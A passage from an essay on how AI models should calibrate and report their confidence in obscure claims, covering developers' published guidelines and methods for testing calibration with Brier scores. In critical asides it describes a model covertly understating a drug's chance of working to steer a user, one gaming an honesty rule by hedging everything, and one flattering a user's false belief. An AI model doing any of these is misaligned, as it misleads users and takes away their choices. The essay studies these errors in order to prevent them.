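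If the model thinks the drug has a 20% chance of working, it should say so, even though a cautious developer might prefer it to say 2%. The user may know something the model doesn't, such as that the standard treatment has already failed her or that she can't tolerate it. In that case she has much less to lose, and a 20% chance may be the best one left. A model that understates the chance to steer her away takes that decision from her without telling her. It can give its real estimate and still warn her plainly not to stop a treatment that is working.

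A model should look harder for evidence when the stakes are higher. Ten minutes in a Russian trial registry would be worthwhile for the drug but not for the creativity exercise. Some philosophers, including Jason Stanley, also argue that a person needs stronger evidence to *know* something when more depends on it. If they are right, a model should be slower to say outright that a drug works than that an exercise does, even though the stakes don't change how probable either claim is.

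For the user with back pain, a credence of 24% might justify a few sessions if the device is cheap and safe and she continues her usual care, but it would not justify flying to the institute or giving up physiotherapy.

### What developers ask of their models

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish documents describing how they want their models to behave. In January 2026, Anthropic released a new constitution for Claude, replacing a 2023 version that Fortune (2026) describes as a list of principles from sources such as the UN's declaration of human rights and Apple's terms of service. Anthropic treats the new document as the final authority on Claude's behaviour and uses it throughout training, including to rank possible answers.

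In the constitution, Anthropic says it wants Claude's confidence to follow the evidence and sound reasoning, even when this means disagreeing with an official scientific body, and wants Claude to convey neither more nor less confidence than it has. The constitution also says that seeking the truth may require disagreeing with experts, and it warns against empty praise for speculative ideas. A model following this guidance would avoid both errors, neither dismissing the Russian trials for lack of official approval nor telling Brooks that he had broken encryption.

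OpenAI last revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says the document is now based on five values. One is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. Another is human agency, which means strengthening people's ability to understand and choose for themselves.

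*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's warning against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" and so substitutes its own judgement for the user's. The model may point out consequences the user has overlooked, but the decision remains hers. In the drug example, the model would break this rule if it lowered a credence to protect her, but it could still warn her openly.

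OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record that an earlier update, in August 2026, clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, as in a question that begins "Since this method cures back pain". The update also added a section on being clear about capabilities and limits, which would naturally include the limits of a search. The October 2025 version already listed expressing uncertainty among the ways to reduce the harm from mistakes such as wrong medication doses (OpenAI, 2025).

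These principles are good, but they leave most of the problem unsolved. A model can accept that it should be honest about its uncertainty and still not know whether to be 5% or 50% sure of the back-pain method. Mowshowitz complains that several considerations already settle the answers to many of the new examples in the Model Spec, so they teach little about difficult cases. A dozen positive papers from one institute would make a better example, because honesty, caution and respect for the user's choice all bear on the answer, but none of them determines how confident the model should be.

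Having a rule also doesn't guarantee that the model follows it. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's answers may fall short of the constitution. When OpenAI evaluated how well its models comply with the Model Spec, the later GPT-5 models scored in the mid-to-high 80s. A model could score this well and still be poorly calibrated. For example, it could satisfy a rule about expressing uncertainty by hedging every sentence, which would leave users unable to tell which claims are more likely to be true.

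### How to test the procedure

The direct test of a model's calibration is to ask it for credences in claims from obscure work, wait until someone settles the claims, and count how many at each credence were true. The larger trial of DMB-I could provide one such claim in 2027. A few hundred claims would be enough to learn something about the model's calibration. If a perfectly calibrated model gives 100 claims a credence of 20%, the number that turn out true could easily be anywhere from 12 to 28. With only a dozen claims, a wide range of results would be compatible with good calibration.

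Researchers can avoid waiting years by testing the model on claims settled after its training ended. To keep the answers from the model, its search tool would need to hide every page published after the result, including registry updates and press releases. This is hard because websites often change old pages without changing the date. Training cut-offs are also less sharp than developers announce, so the training data may include some of the results. One precaution is to ask the model directly about each outcome and discard any claim whose outcome seems to have been in its training data.

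Counting right and wrong answers would be a poor way to score the test, since the rock would do very well. A better measure is the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the credence and the outcome, with 1 for true and 0 for false. Lower is better, and a model gets its best expected score by stating the credence it really has. Suppose that 30 of 300 claims are true:

| Strategy | Correct if forced to answer yes or no | Brier score |
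|---|---|---|
| Always say 0% | 90% | 0.100 |
| Always say 10% | 90% | 0.090 |
| Say 40% for 60 claims, of which 24 are true, and 2.5% for the other 240, of which 6 are true | 90% | 0.068 |

All three strategies give the same yes-or-no answers because none assigns a probability above 50%. Only the last one uses information about individual claims, which improves only its Brier score.

To find out whether the six steps help, researchers could put each claim to the same model in three ways. The first would ask only for a probability, the second would set out the steps, and the third would ask the model to think in any way it liked for as long as the steps take. Without the third, the researchers couldn't tell whether an improvement came from the steps or from the extra thinking. They could also vary the language and the authority metadata, and check whether any change in credence matches a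 difference in how often such claims turn out to be true.

Historical cases could provide more tests, but most are compromised because their outcomes are in every current model's training data, as with cytisine and latrepirdine. Researchers could instead train a model only on text from before 2006 and give it the East German and Bulgarian papers. That model would be weaker than today's because it would have less text to learn from, so a failure might reflect its weakness more than a flaw in the procedure.

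The hardest problem is that people tend to pay for trials of treatments that already look promising or profitable, so a model could be well calibrated on those and badly wrong about the manuals that nobody tests. The only real remedy is to pick obscure claims at random and pay to test them. This would be cheap for mathematics and software, affordable for a creativity exercise and very expensive for drugs. Back-pain devices would fall somewhere in between, because a sham-controlled trial needs patients, a clinic and several months, but doesn't require developing a new molecule.
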